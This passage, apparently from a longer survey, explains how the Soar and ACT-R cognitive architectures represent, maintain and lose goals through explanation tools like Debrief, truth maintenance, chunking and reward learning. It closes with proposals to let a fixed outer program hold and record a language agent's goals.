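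Soar's *trace* command controls how much Soar prints during a run. At the default level, it prints only operators and states, as in the robot example. Higher levels add rule firings, then every change to working memory, then every preference. The user can also limit the depth of the stack, which is useful when a program keeps creating empty substates.

These tools suit people who know the program, because the answers consist largely of rule names.

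### Inferring a student's goals

Nobody can print a student's working memory, so the tutoring programs that John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building in the 1980s inferred students' goals from their actions. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of this work, which covered geometry, algebra and programming in LISP.

Each tutor contained production rules that could solve the same problems as the student. For example, when the goal was to prove two triangles congruent, one geometry rule set the subgoal of proving that their corresponding parts were congruent. Whenever the student took a step, the tutor looked for a sequence of rule firings that would produce it. The tutor let the student continue if the step was on a correct path, and displayed a message about the mistake if the step matched a rule for a common one. The group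 called this method model tracing.

The same step can serve different goals. In one exercise, a student has to define two variables, one for a list and one for a counter. When the student starts to define a variable, the tutor can't determine which one it will be, so it displays a menu for the student to choose from. In the early tutors, students also had to correct any step that the rules couldn't interpret before they could continue. Model tracing worked partly because the tutors restricted what students could do and asked them about their intentions when these were unclear.

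Some evidence suggests that the rules corresponded to real units of skill. Anderson estimated that a one-semester LISP course required about 500 of them. When the group sorted students' errors by rule, the errors declined with practice along a regular curve. They found no such regularity when they sorted the same work by visible features, such as whether the student was writing a variable. Because these results are averages over many students, they are better evidence that the rules describe what students learn than that a particular student had a particular goal at a given moment.

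The tutors also showed students the goals. Anderson and his colleagues thought students found geometry proofs and some kinds of programming hard partly because teachers never made the goal structure explicit. The LISP tutor displayed a labelled placeholder for each piece of code the student still had to write. The geometry tutor drew the proof as a graph, with the given facts at the bottom and the statement to prove at the top.

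The results varied by subject:

- In geometry, students who had a computer to themselves scored about 14 points higher on an 80-point test than similar students without the tutor. Students who shared a computer gained about 4 points, which was not a statistically reliable difference.
- In a laboratory study of LISP, students with the tutor finished the exercises 64% faster and scored 30% higher on later tests.
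- In algebra, the tutor made no difference. Anderson and colleagues mainly blamed its display, which broke calculations down into boxes that students couldn't easily relate to the line-by-line working they had to do on paper.

The algebra result suggests that a display can represent a problem's structure correctly and still not help the reader. The tutors that succeeded also corrected mistakes and gave hints, so their success doesn't show that displaying goals helped.

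Mark Singley tested the display of goals more directly, with a tutor for calculus problems in which students use the chain rule to work out how fast one quantity changes from the rate of another. In a first experiment with a basic version, he recorded students thinking aloud as they tried to work backwards from the quantity they wanted, and found that they had trouble keeping track of their subgoals. He then added a panel where students could post their subgoals, with active ones boxed and achieved ones shaded. In the experiment he published in 1990, students solved problems faster and more accurately with the panel, and many of the benefits lasted after he removed it.

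Singley suggested that the panel might have served as an external memory for goals that students would otherwise have lost, or that posting goals might have taught them how the problems were structured. The benefits lasted after the panel was gone, which favours the second explanation, because an external memory helps only while it is available. This also suggests that posting goals changed how the students thought, so the panel may have done more than record goals they would have had anyway.

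### Explaining a simulated pilot's decisions

TacAir-Soar was a Soar program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in military exercises. Its users needed to know whether it made decisions as a trained pilot would, which was hard to judge from the flight path alone. Reading a trace was impractical because a typical run involved more than 6,000 rule firings.

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes a program called Debrief, which answered questions about a mission after it was over. (This is W. Lewis Johnson, not the Johnson who compared Soar with ACT-R.) Debrief didn't read out the pilot's goals. It reran decisions under altered conditions to find out what they had depended on. Suppose the user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks for the reason:

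1. During the mission, Debrief had stored this decision, along with everything relevant that had changed in working memory since the previous one. It now uses these records to reconstruct the situation.
2. It runs the pilot's rules on the reconstruction, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that they select the weapons operator again.
3. It removes one fact and repeats the run. If the rules now select a different action, the fact was significant.
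4. If a significant fact concerns an object with several properties, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tests the properties in the same way.

For this decision, Debrief needed seven altered runs, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which of its properties did. Soar learned new rules during these runs, so Debrief could skip tests that would have revealed nothing. The explanation included the fact that the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception. It also included an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, flying towards the enemy aircraft and reducing the distance.

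Debrief in effect automated the editing test by changing the contents of working memory and observing whether behaviour changed. It had to work this way because a Soar program can't examine its own rules. Johnson describes this limitation as deliberate, because people also have difficulty inspecting their own memory processes.

Debrief could miss some of the pilot's reasons because it tested them by removing facts one at a time. If the pilot fired partly because there was no friendly aircraft nearby, there might be no fact to remove. Programmers could get round this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown" for missing information. Debrief could also miss a reason when either of two reports would have justified firing, because removing one left the other and neither appeared to matter. A person also had to specify in advance which parts of working memory were relevant to explanations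 and which operators counted as decisions.

By 1994, Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event in fights against one or two aircraft. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried it, and Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot and for building confidence in it. He gives no figures, and a plausible explanation can build confidence even when it is wrong. The pilots often wanted to know why the program believed something, so Johnson added a question type for this. When asked why the rules of engagement allowed it to fire, Debrief gave three grounds that a list of goals would not have contained: the other aircraft was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

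### Displaying goals to the people in charge

According to *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006), Debrief ran inside the agent it was explaining and slowed it down. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt worked at Soar Technology, a company that builds Soar agents, and preferred to keep the explanations in a separate program. They started from VISTA, a 2002 toolkit for building displays of what an agent is doing. One display, the Situational Awareness Panel, showed TacAir-Soar's goals and perceptions beside a radar picture. It also kept a log so users could replay the mission.

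Taylor and colleagues found that a log of the agent's behaviour was not enough to answer users' questions, such as what a goal was for or why the agent had not fired. The log might show that the agent had a goal called "get-missile-lar", but users had to know that LAR stands for launch acceptability region, the area from which the missile can be fired, and why the agent was trying to reach it. The new version therefore combined the log with two hand-written bodies of knowledge, one about air combat and one about the agent's design. Users could click on a goal to see its purpose, the conditions that had led to it and the alternatives the agent was not pursuing.

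This made the display easier to understand but less direct, because it took each goal's purpose from a description of the design rather than from the running agent. If a programmer changed the rules and forgot to update the description, the display would show the old purpose. Taylor and colleagues accepted explanations "a step removed" from the agent's internals in return for a system that could work with other kinds of agent.

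They tested the panel on six software testers and six engineers with experience of programming agents. Each participant studied a description of how an interception should go, then watched three recorded missions and judged whether the agent had behaved correctly. The agent behaved correctly in one mission, selected the wrong missile in another, and started the interception too early in the third. Half of each group used the full panel, and the other half used a reduced version that showed the aircraft's movements and weapons but not the agent's goals.

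Most participants in both groups answered correctly when they could see the agent's decisions in how it flew. Those with the full panel were better at describing decisions they couldn't see directly, gave more accurate times and distances, and were more consistent across missions. Errors were hardest to notice when the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. A display of goals ought to be most useful in these cases, because watching the aircraft is not enough.

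The study can't show how much the goals contributed. Each condition had only six people, and the full panel also had written summaries, mission milestones and the enemy's range and bearing. The range and bearing alone could explain the more accurate distances.

### What a goal stack doesn't contain

These tools had to add a lot to what the agents stored, partly because a Soar substate records why work stopped rather than the agent's goal. After an operator no-change, a reader can usually infer the goal from the pending operator. After a tie, the substate lists the candidates but not the criterion for choosing between them. In the eight puzzle, that criterion was in a scoring rule, not on the stack.

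The purpose of the whole task may be missing too. Soar's working memory has no predefined structure for goals, as Laird explains, so programmers decide how to represent them, if at all. They have not settled on one convention. In *Soar Programmer's Guide*, Marinier refers to two approaches, the New Goal System and the Michigan approach, and tries to support both. A general-purpose display therefore can't look up the task goal in a Soar program until someone configures it for that program's convention.

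Even when a goal appears in the trace, a reader has to trust the programmer's name for it. According to Laird, the architectures fix the meaning of only a small set of built-in symbols, such as commands to memory and reports of whether a retrieval succeeded. The word "tie" in an impasse record belongs to this set, but a name such as "pick-up" gets its meaning from the rules that use it. If a programmer copies the rules for picking up a block, edits them to push it instead, and forgets to change the name, the arm will push blocks while the trace prints "pick-up".

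A hand-written goal structure can therefore pass the test of content only for a reader who has checked its names against the rules. TacAir-Soar's programmers could do that but the Navy pilots could not, which is one reason the pilots needed an explanation based on what the rules did.

### The numbers behind the wall

Completeness is harder, because numbers that never appear in working memory also influence what an agent does. Laird distinguishes agent data from agent metadata. Agent data are the facts, goals and rules that make up the agent's knowledge. Metadata are data about those items, such as the activation of a memory or the utility of a rule. The architecture creates and updates metadata as it runs, but rules can neither test nor change them, a separation Laird calls a "wall".

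An ACT-R agent has only indirect access to the quantities that govern its memory and choices. It can rehearse a fact to raise its activation, or infer how strong a memory is from how long it took to retrieve. But it can't look up the utility that made it choose one rule over another, so the ACT-R model that guessed between two buttons could not have reported why it favoured one.

A person watching a Soar agent can inspect some internal data that the agent itself cannot. Soar's trace options can print tied operators' scores, changes to values during reinforcement learning, and a log of activation in working memory. A simpler example is the number Soar gives every element in working memory to distinguish it from an identical one deleted earlier. A user can print these numbers, but no rule can match on them.

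The architectures also keep records of where data came from. When a Soar rule adds something to working memory, Soar saves a copy of the rule and the elements that satisfied its conditions. The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes similar records for items the architecture creates itself, such as the list of candidates in a tie. Soar needs these records to learn new rules, but a person can also use them to trace a result back through the reasoning that produced it. ACT-R's built-in record contains only the last rule that fired, which is enough for a learning method that combines two consecutive rules. Anyone who wants a longer history has to log it during the run.

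An account the agent gave later would be less complete. Soar's current episodic memory stores snapshots of the top state but leaves out the substates created by impasses. An agent that used it to explain an earlier decision could recall the situation and the motor command, but not the subgoals in between, unless its programmer had made it save them separately.

Laird suggests that future versions might let rules read some metadata but not change it. For example, a retrieved memory could include its activation as a sign of how confident the agent should be in it. The agent would still need to know, or learn, what the activation value meant.

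For a hand-written agent, the reply largely succeeds. A patient reader with the rules, logs and derivations can account for each action, apart from random choices. The whole system is then open to inspection, but its goal structure is still incomplete, because the reader has to reconstruct some of the agent's aims from material that nobody labelled as a goal.

Reward is the clearest example of what goal structures left out. Both architectures adjust utilities according to reward, a number indicating how well things are going. In ACT-R, a reward changes the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous one. The reward may come from rules or from a calculation built into the architecture, and Laird classes it as neither agent data nor metadata. Suppose a simulated pilot received a small reward for saving fuel. Over many missions, rules for flying at an economical speed would gain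 utility, and the pilot might start to arrive late at interceptions. Its goal would still be to intercept the enemy. A log would show that certain utilities had risen, but someone would have to examine how the designers had calculated the reward to find out that the pilot had learned to save fuel.

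## Whether goal structures stay accurate as the world changes and the agent learns

A goal structure that is accurate when an agent starts a task can become inaccurate if the world changes so that a subgoal no longer makes sense, or if the agent learns to act without the subgoal. Soar's designers added a mechanism to deal with changes in the world, but Soar's learning method makes subgoals disappear with practice.

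### Conclusions that lapse and changes that stay

As the earlier robot example showed, Soar withdraws a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions stop holding. With this form of truth maintenance, nobody has to write extra rules to remove outdated conclusions.

Soar has to treat the results of actions differently, so changes made by an operator last until a rule removes them. In the Soar manual's example of placing one block on another, the lower block must be clear before the move and is no longer clear afterwards. If the record of the move lasted only while the lower block was clear, Soar would delete it immediately. Programs also need lasting items to remember things they no longer perceive.

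These items cause trouble in substates. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, call them assumptions, because the program keeps treating them as true without checking. In one of their examples, from an experimental system, a robot arm is holding block 2, with a substate for putting it down. An operator in the substate finds an empty place on the table and stores its location. Block 3 then appears there. Soar updates what the arm perceives, but the stored item still marks the place as empty, so the arm tries to put block 2 where block 3 is.

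TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, had more than 450 subtasks and sometimes worked more than ten levels deep. Suppose the pilot is allowed to use deadly force and has to choose between an offensive and a defensive attack. It counts the combatant aircraft on each side and stores the count. The enemy has more, so the pilot selects a defensive attack. One enemy then flees, which makes the sides equal. The pilot's rules now call for an offensive attack, but it continues the defensive one because the old count is still stored. Meanwhile, its partner may be acting as if it has switched.

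In this case, the goal stack would correctly show that the pilot was carrying out a defensive attack, but a reader who knew the rules would also wrongly infer that the enemy had more aircraft.

Soar already checked for changes in the facts that had caused an impasse, but not in other facts that the program came to depend on while working in the resulting substate.

### Ending a substate when its basis changes

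Programmers could write rules to remove outdated assumptions, but a rule for discarding the pilot's count has to anticipate everything at every higher level that could make the count wrong. In Wray and Laird's experience with TacAir-Soar, such rules took a lot of work and were rarely complete, and the resulting failures were hard to understand or reproduce.

Members of the Soar group at the University of Michigan first tried keeping a separate record of the reasons for each assumption. In tests on a flight simulator, the agent needed at least twice as much time as before. The number of records also kept growing during manoeuvres that lasted several minutes, so the group gave up on the idea.

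Wray and Laird's solution was to keep one record for the whole substate:

1. When an operator in the substate stores an assumption, Soar traces it back through the rules that produced it, until it reaches facts in higher states.
2. Soar adds those facts to the substate's list.
3. If any fact on the list changes, Soar deletes the substate, everything in it and any substates below it.
4. If the program still can't proceed without a substate, Soar creates a new one and the work starts again.

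For a substate with n items, the computation needed to maintain this list grows at most in proportion to n, while separate records could require computation proportional to n². But with this list, Soar also discards work that the change didn't affect. When an enemy plane flees, for example, the pilot has to count all the aircraft again. Wray and Laird argue that a well-designed subtask depends mostly on one small set of facts, so Soar won't often discard work that is still valid.

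They tested the new version by converting agents that other people had written for the old one. One built a tower from 981 different starting arrangements of three blocks. The others came from a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, in which a lead pilot and a wing pilot flew a patrol for ten simulated minutes. The table gives averages before and after the conversion:

| Agent | Rules | Rule firings | Processor time |
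|---|---|---|---|
| Tower builder | 188 → 175 | 720 → 856 | 413 → 392 ms |
| Lead pilot | 591 → 539 | 2,438 → 2,064 | 1,683 → 1,030 ms |
| Wing pilot | 591 → 539 | 16,540 → 6,321 | 12,576 → 2,175 ms |

All three agents needed fewer rules. The rules that Wray and Laird removed from the pilots included 44 that only kept different levels consistent. The tower builder made more decisions, 141 on average instead of 87, because Soar kept deleting substates and creating them again. It still ran slightly faster, but only because its new set of rules took less time to match, which may not happen in other programs. The wing pilot's large improvement was mainly a side effect of having its motor commands in the top state, where every subtask could check them, so it stopped issuing the same command twice.

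After the conversion, the pilots took 0.95 seconds to fire a missile once an enemy came into range, up from 0.27, partly because Soar restarted the aiming subtasks whenever the situation changed. Wray and Laird say the delay made no tactical difference.

These figures suggest that the repair is practical, but they don't measure how often the older agents had acted on outdated assumptions. In a small, more direct test of the repair, Wray and Laird gave the old and new tower builders the moving-block problem. The old one failed, while the new one abandoned the subtask of putting block 2 on the table and stacked it on block 3 instead, although nobody had written rules for blocks that move by themselves.

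The conversion also showed that some of the old pilots' rules had depended on inconsistency. For instance, a rule might start cleaning up only when the reason for a subtask had gone but the subtask was still there. Someone reading the goal stack at that moment would have seen a subtask that no longer had a reason, because the programmer had planned it that way.

### What the repair leaves out

Soar now applies this check to every substate, using a record the manual calls the Goal Dependency Set. The check guarantees that the assumptions in a substate are consistent with the states above. Two assumptions in the same state can still contradict each other unless a rule prevents it, and Soar can't respond to a change the agent hasn't perceived. ACT-R has no equivalent check. A goal stays in its buffer until a rule changes or replaces it, even if the reason for it no longer holds.

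The repair also makes it difficult to remember things in a substate. A pilot that needs to know how high an enemy was flying a minute ago can't keep the figure in a substate, because Soar deletes the substate when the altitude changes. The figure has to go in the top state, which has no higher state to check it against, so a programmer has to write rules for updating and removing it. A reader may therefore find old facts in the top state without the subgoals they once served.

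An agent can lose a goal when its task is interrupted. Wray and Laird discuss a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. When Soar drops the cooking substate, it also drops the subgoals of cooking, so the goal stack no longer shows a pan on the stove. The programmer has to make the agent leave a record in the top state. Wray and Laird say that such problems caused little difficulty in the agents they built later. But Marinier's *Concurrent goals*, a page for Soar programmers, still warns that a long-running goal can be "blown away" by the Goal Dependency Set, and suggests ways to make goals safe to interrupt.

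### How Soar turns a subgoal into a rule

Chunking also relies on knowing what a result depended on. Laird and colleagues show how it works with goal G3 in the eight puzzle, where the program tried moving tile 6 down on an imagined board and scored the move 1. Soar then built a rule as follows:

1. It started from the result, the score of 1, which belonged to an object outside G3.
2. It found the rule that had produced the score. This rule had compared the imagined board with the desired one. The desired board existed before G3, so the part that the rule had tested became a condition of the new rule.
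3. The imagined board existed only inside G3, so Soar traced it back to the rule that had made the move. That rule had tested which cell was blank and which tile was next to it on the real board. These facts also became conditions.
4. Soar replaced the particular tile, cells and boards with variables, and made the score the action.

Roughly, the learned rule gives a score of 1 to a move the program is evaluating if the move would slide a tile into the blank and the blank is where that tile belongs. The program had only considered moving tile 6 down, but the learned rule works for any tile from any side because none of the rules that produced the score had tested the tile's number or the direction of the move. Soar also left out rules that had fired without contributing to the score, such as the one that copied the other tiles onto the imagined board.

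In a different eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 positions without learning. With learning on, it examined 15, because rules learned from the early moves helped with later ones. When it solved the same problem again, it examined 10. However, learning didn't improve the imperfect scoring method, and the learned rules repeated its mistakes without the calculations that might have revealed them.

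The effect was larger in R1-Soar, the rebuilt program for configuring computers. Laird and colleagues ran a small configuration task on three versions, which differed in how many rules for choosing between operators the researchers had written by hand:

| Hand-written choice rules | Decision cycles without learning | While learning | On a repeat after learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
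| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The task needs at least seven decision cycles, so Soar made no unnecessary decisions after learning. The repeat used exactly the same task, so those results show how well Soar could reuse a solution but don't test how well it would handle new orders.

A more realistic test used 15 different orders and a larger version of the program. Soar learned only from the subgoals at the bottom of the hierarchy, which tend to produce the most widely useful rules. During the first learning pass, the orders took 14% fewer decisions on average, and most of the reduction came from rules that Soar had learned earlier in the same order. Rules from previous orders made little difference overall and sometimes sent the program down a wrong path. After two learning passes, the total reduction was 84%, and 11 of the 15 orders took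 nine decisions.

### How ACT-R merges rules

ACT-R's learning method, production compilation, works in smaller steps. When two rules fire in succession, ACT-R tries to merge them into one. If the first rule requests a fact from memory and the second uses it, ACT-R can build the fact into the merged rule, which then fires without retrieving it.

In the earlier algebra example, ACT-R could merge the rule that requests the sum of 7 and 5 with the rule that uses the answer. The merged rule would change any equation of the form ax − 5 = 7 into ax = 12 in 0.05 seconds instead of 0.30. It would apply only to these two numbers, whereas the original pair of rules could handle any subtraction for which the model remembered the sum.

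Merging rules can remove goals in the same way. Suppose one rule sets the goal of dealing with a carry in column addition, and the next acts on that goal by adding 1 to the column. A merged rule would add the 1 immediately, so the goal would never appear in the goal buffer.

The change is gradual, because in current versions of ACT-R a new rule starts with a low utility and gains some each time the model forms it again. ACT-R also can't merge two rules if the first makes the model look at a symbol and the second responds to whatever is there, because the symbol may be different next time. The model's interactions with the outside world therefore remain visible after practice, even when the thinking between them no longer is.

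### Fewer goals with practice

Once chunking has supplied a missing rule, the same situation no longer causes an impasse, so Soar creates no subgoal. A practised Soar agent therefore shows fewer goals than a novice doing the same task, even if they make the same movements. A short list of goals could mean that an agent has simple aims, or that it has learned to pursue complicated ones without stopping to work out how. (Compiling the reasoning of a language agent into faster responses could have a similar effect.)

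In a blocks-world example from the Soar manual's chapter on learning, an agent much like the earlier robot arm learns a rule that responds directly to pick-up. If the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the rule sends the command to move it above the block. A trace would still show pick-up, but not the smaller operator that used to appear below it. Further learning can remove higher levels too, because Soar can learn new rules from the firing of rules it has already learned.

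Practice doesn't remove every goal, though. The rule learned in the eight puzzle still tests the desired board. If someone changes that desired board, the rule will give different scores, so the stored goal still passes the editing test. Practice removes only the intermediate goals, which Soar created to work out how to reach the desired board.

A programmer who wants to keep those goals visible can leave chunking off, which is now Soar's default, or turn it off only in states where people need to follow the reasoning. The R1-Soar results suggest that this could require many more decisions. Without chunking, the version with no hand-written choice rules would need 1,731 decisions every time it did the task, instead of seven.

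### Tracing a learned rule to its source

A defender of Soar could reply that practice moves the reasoning into learned rules without hiding it, because those rules are written in the same language as the rules that people write. A reader can print a learned rule to see what it requires, and Soar's *explain* command can show where the rule came from if someone has asked Soar to record the learning. In the pick-up example, the command lists five rule firings that went into the learned rule, including the one that proposed moving the gripper, and shows which firings led to which conditions. Recording all learning slows Soar down so little that the people who wrote the manual often do it while debugging.

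A trained neural network offers nothing like this, so the reply has some force. However, the record describes how the agent reasoned when it learned the rule, which may not be how it would reason now. Soar withdraws an ordinary conclusion when the facts behind it change, but it keeps a learned rule permanently, even if a programmer changes the rules it came from. If someone edits the eight-puzzle program so that putting a tile in place scores 2 instead of 1, the learned rule will still give such moves a score of 1. Because it does so immediately, Soar never creates the subgoal in which the edited rule would fire.

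The manual's definition of a correct learned rule suggests a practical test. If someone stops a correct rule from firing, the agent should create the subgoal again, go through the same reasoning and reach the same result. In the edited eight puzzle, the agent would reach a score of 2, which would reveal the problem, but someone would have to suspect the rule before running the test.

### Rules that apply too widely

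Learned rules can also be wrong from the start. A rule is overgeneral if it fires in situations where the original reasoning would not have happened. Overgeneral rules caused the wrong paths in the R1-Soar test. In 1987, Laird and colleagues listed recovery from such errors among the abilities Soar still lacked.

Soar's developers have since redesigned chunking. Laird credits the new method to Mazin Assanie's 2022 work and says it produces rules that are correct, given the reasoning in the substate, and as general as possible without being overgeneral. Older versions recorded mainly the particular values that rules had matched. The new version also tracks the variables in those rules and any limits on their values.

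The manual compares the two methods on a program that learns subtraction. The old method learned 1,263 rules, and the new one learned eight. In the manual's example, the old rule dealt with taking 7 from 0 when the next digit was also 0 and the one after that was 5. The new rule covers any column that requires borrowing across a zero. Eight rules are much easier to check, but the manual also says that the new analysis makes it "far more difficult" to understand how Soar formed each rule, which is why the developers added the *explain* command.

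Laird's description is also more optimistic than the manual, which still lists several ways to learn an incorrect rule:

- **Missing items.** Suppose that a program looks for dangers in a substate, notes any it finds there, and approves a move if there are no notes. Soar has no practical way to work out which facts in the parent state explain why a note is missing, so it leaves that condition out. The learned rule may then approve a move that the original reasoning would have rejected. Soar can refuse to learn such rules, but the filter is off by default, because in some agents it would prevent all learning.
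- **The order of choices.** A program may select an operator only after it has ruled out all the others, and its conclusion may depend on that. By default, Soar doesn't include the reasons for selecting an operator in the learned rule.
- **Retrieved memories.** If a program retrieves a fact from long-term memory directly into a substate, the fact doesn't become a condition of the learned rule. The rule will go on firing even if the fact changes.

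Designers sometimes deliberately use the gap for retrieved memories. An agent that learns from instructions can store them in long-term memory and retrieve them into the substate, so that the rule it learns works even when the instructions aren't in working memory. The agent can then do the task without being told again, but someone reading the rule won't find the instruction that gave the agent its reason for acting.

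Soar's statistics flag some of these cases, including rules that depended on a missing item or a retrieved memory, so a reader can see which rules deserve suspicion. A flagged rule is not necessarily wrong, and the manual notes that ignoring missing items is perfectly safe in some designs.

### Preferences learned from reward

Tracing is least helpful when Soar learns from reward. For this method, called reinforcement learning, a program needs rules that attach a number to an operator, representing the total reward the agent can expect if it selects that operator. After each step, Soar updates the number. In the simplest case, where one rule supplies it, a standard form of the update is

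new value = old value + a × (reward + g × next value − old value)

Here a is the learning rate, g is a discount on future reward, and the next value is the expected reward of the operator the agent selects next. Suppose a robot's rule gives driving forward a value of 2 when an object is nearby. The robot drives forward and receives no reward, but its next operator has a value of 5. With a at 0.3 and g at 0.9, the value of driving forward rises to 2 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2.75. After many attempts, the robot will tend to choose the movements that let it pick up the object soonest.

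Like other "indifferent" preferences, these numbers prevent ties, so Soar doesn't create a subgoal for comparing the operators. If someone asks why the robot drove forward instead of turning, the answer is that 2.75 was higher than some other number, or that Soar picked the lower-valued option at random to explore. A log could show every change to the number, but it would contain a history of rewards and no reasoning.

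Chunking can't turn such a choice into an ordinary rule. It relies on a substate producing the same result every time, which isn't true if the agent may choose differently next time. A rule learned from one lucky or unlucky choice would make that choice permanent. The current version of chunking therefore rejects a rule if its result depended on an operator that Soar selected at random or by learned numbers. Laird says the developers plan to allow such rules once an agent has enough experience to show that they are very likely correct.

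Some of the agent's priorities can remain readable, because Soar uses the learned numbers only when other preferences don't settle the choice. If a programmer writes a rule that rejects any movement that would cause a collision, no amount of reward will override it, and the numbers affect only the choice among the remaining movements.

Chunking and reward can also contribute to the same rule. Suppose an agent plans ahead in a substate, without relying on random or learned choices, and calculates the reward it expects from a move. Soar can learn a rule that assigns this value to the move immediately, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the value as the agent gains experience. A reader can use the *explain* command to trace the original value back to the plan, but after a few hundred adjustments, the value the agent uses to choose moves may have little to do with that plan.

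## The case for using these mechanisms in language agents and other learned systems

Soar's record of a failed decision is dependable because no rule can alter it, and it would remain dependable if the agent's knowledge came from a trained model instead of hand-written rules. The proposal for language agents is therefore that the model supply the knowledge while a fixed outer program holds the goals, detects impasses and opens subproblems with clear limits.

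### A program that holds the goals

Suppose a coding agent has to stop a website from crashing when someone uploads an empty file. Under this proposal, the run could go as follows:

1. The program stores the goal and asks the model for possible fixes.
2. The model suggests three: reject empty files, make the file reader accept them, or catch the error and log it.
3. The program finds no clear favourite, so it records a tie and opens a subproblem for choosing among the three. The subproblem gets its own copy of the code and a limit of ten model calls.
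4. Inside the subproblem, the model tries the fixes on the copy and runs the tests.
5. The program accepts only the name of one of the fixes, or a report that none worked. It then deletes the copy and applies the chosen fix to the real code.
6. The program saves a rule for similar cases, including the conditions that made this fix the right one.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, write the division of labour as two equations:

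p = LLM(w, i, q)

a = G(x, p)

The model receives some working material w, the current goal i and any open subproblem q, and produces a proposal p. The outer program G then chooses an action a based on p and the whole stored state x, which also includes the remaining budget and an estimate of uncertainty. The model can propose dropping a goal, but only G can drop it.

If this worked, a reader could see which problem the agent was working on and what failure had led to it, and the model couldn't write a false reason into the record. Nobody would have to write hundreds of rules by hand, which is the main practical obstacle to using Soar. The same program could supervise other learned systems, such as a network that chooses a robot's movements. It wouldn't guarantee that the model pursued the goal it received.

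### Commitment and reconsideration

In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) listed solutions that recur in older architectures and looked for them in language agents. They found many systems that break tasks into parts, including Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning. They deliberately counted partial versions.

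They found explicit commitment much less often. Soar commits to an operator by selecting it, and can withdraw it later. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, another older family of agents, generate options, commit to one as an intention and reconsider it from time to time. ReAct, a widely copied method in which a language model alternates between written thoughts and actions, has no separate step for committing. A ReAct agent could write that it should look at the file reader first, but then edit the upload page instead. Since nothing marks the written statement as a commitment, a supervising program has nothing to compare the edit with.

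Wray and his co-authors ask whether adding a commitment step would improve ReAct's results, but they don't test it. They argue that an agent with explicit commitments will need to reconsider them and decide when to abandon them, and that chat models tend to resist major changes of direction. In 2025 they found that mainstream language agents had not yet adopted either reconsideration or knowledge compilation, in which an agent saves the result of its reasoning for immediate reuse, as Soar does by chunking. The closest they found to knowledge compilation was ExpeL, which draws general lessons from earlier attempts, but only in a separate training stage.

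By July 2026 there were more examples of commitment. Fan and Lan describe hybrids of BDI systems and language models that keep beliefs, goals and plans explicit, and the Cognitive Control Architecture, a security system that compares an agent's actions with a stored graph of what the agent is supposed to do and examines any departure more closely. Fan and Lan think these systems are still too specialised, and propose a general record that would store each goal with its rationale, its plan, the conditions for continuing, the events that should prompt reconsideration, and how it ended.

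A reader would learn more from such a record than from a Soar substate, which doesn't show whether the agent achieved its goal. The program can fill in the budget and the time a goal ended, but the rationale would probably come from the model, and it can be plausible but wrong.

### Templates and interpretability

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that designers should borrow tested structures instead of inventing new ones for each agent. They define a template as a graph without loops, whose points are language models or tools and whose arrows show where each output goes. One of their examples, the Modular Agentic Planner, has six modules inspired by functions of the prefrontal cortex, including one that breaks down tasks and one that checks for errors. It does well on planning problems such as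 the Tower of Hanoi.

Liu and colleagues say that templates make agents more interpretable, but their position paper doesn't measure this. A template does show which module produced an output and which module received it, so a reader can see when the error monitor rejected a move. However, "error monitor" is a designer's label, like the name of a Soar operator, and the template doesn't show how the model inside that module produced the rejection. A template is also fixed before the run, so it can't show which subgoals a particular problem will produce.

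Liu and colleagues concede that many designs for breaking down tasks predate reasoning models, which can often do this themselves. This weakens the argument that an outer program improves performance. It also makes the program's record less informative, because if the model solves in a single call what would otherwise have taken three subproblems, the record will contain only the original goal. Similarly, a practised Soar agent shows fewer goals than an unpractised one.

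### A search for Soar's mechanism in current agents

Fan and Lan made the most detailed comparison of older architectures with current agents. They reviewed ten architectures, eight general programs for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems, all published by 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they recorded the state it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what persists, what counts as failure, how it learns and what limits its resources.

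They then gave each match between an old mechanism and a new one two codes. The first describes the relationship. E1 means that the new system's designers cite the old architecture as a source, E2 that the structure corresponds, E3 that a different structure does a similar job, and E4 that the two look alike with no sign of borrowing. The second code describes how much of the mechanism the new system implements:

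| Code | What the new system has |
|---|---|
| D0 | a similar idea or label |
| D1 | a similar operation that a program can call |
| D2 | explicit stored state, such as a record of an intention |
| D3 | a trigger that makes the system act on that state |
| D4 | control that changes with experience |

The two codes are independent, so a system can cite Soar and implement very little of it, or do something similar without any known connection. For Soar's impasses and chunking, the closest matches were these:

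| System | What it does | Codes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | classifies a tool's error and looks up a recovery | E3, D3 | a protected subproblem and a learned rule |
| AgentDebugX | looks for the cause of a failure, then repairs and reruns | E3, D3 | the same |
| Shepherd | lets another agent return to an earlier point in a run, branch off and replay it | E2, D3 | an impasse that starts the branch, and a learned rule |
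| Reflexion, AgentHER | use failed attempts to change later behaviour | E3, D4 | learning tied to one bounded subproblem |

None of the reviewed systems combined all four parts of Soar's mechanism: a recognised type of impasse, a substate that can't damage the work above it, a prescribed kind of result, and a learned rule restricted to the conditions that mattered. Fan and Lan think one reason is that current software divides control among separately designed components. A program that detects failures can't safely create a reusable rule if a different component holds the record of what the agent was doing.

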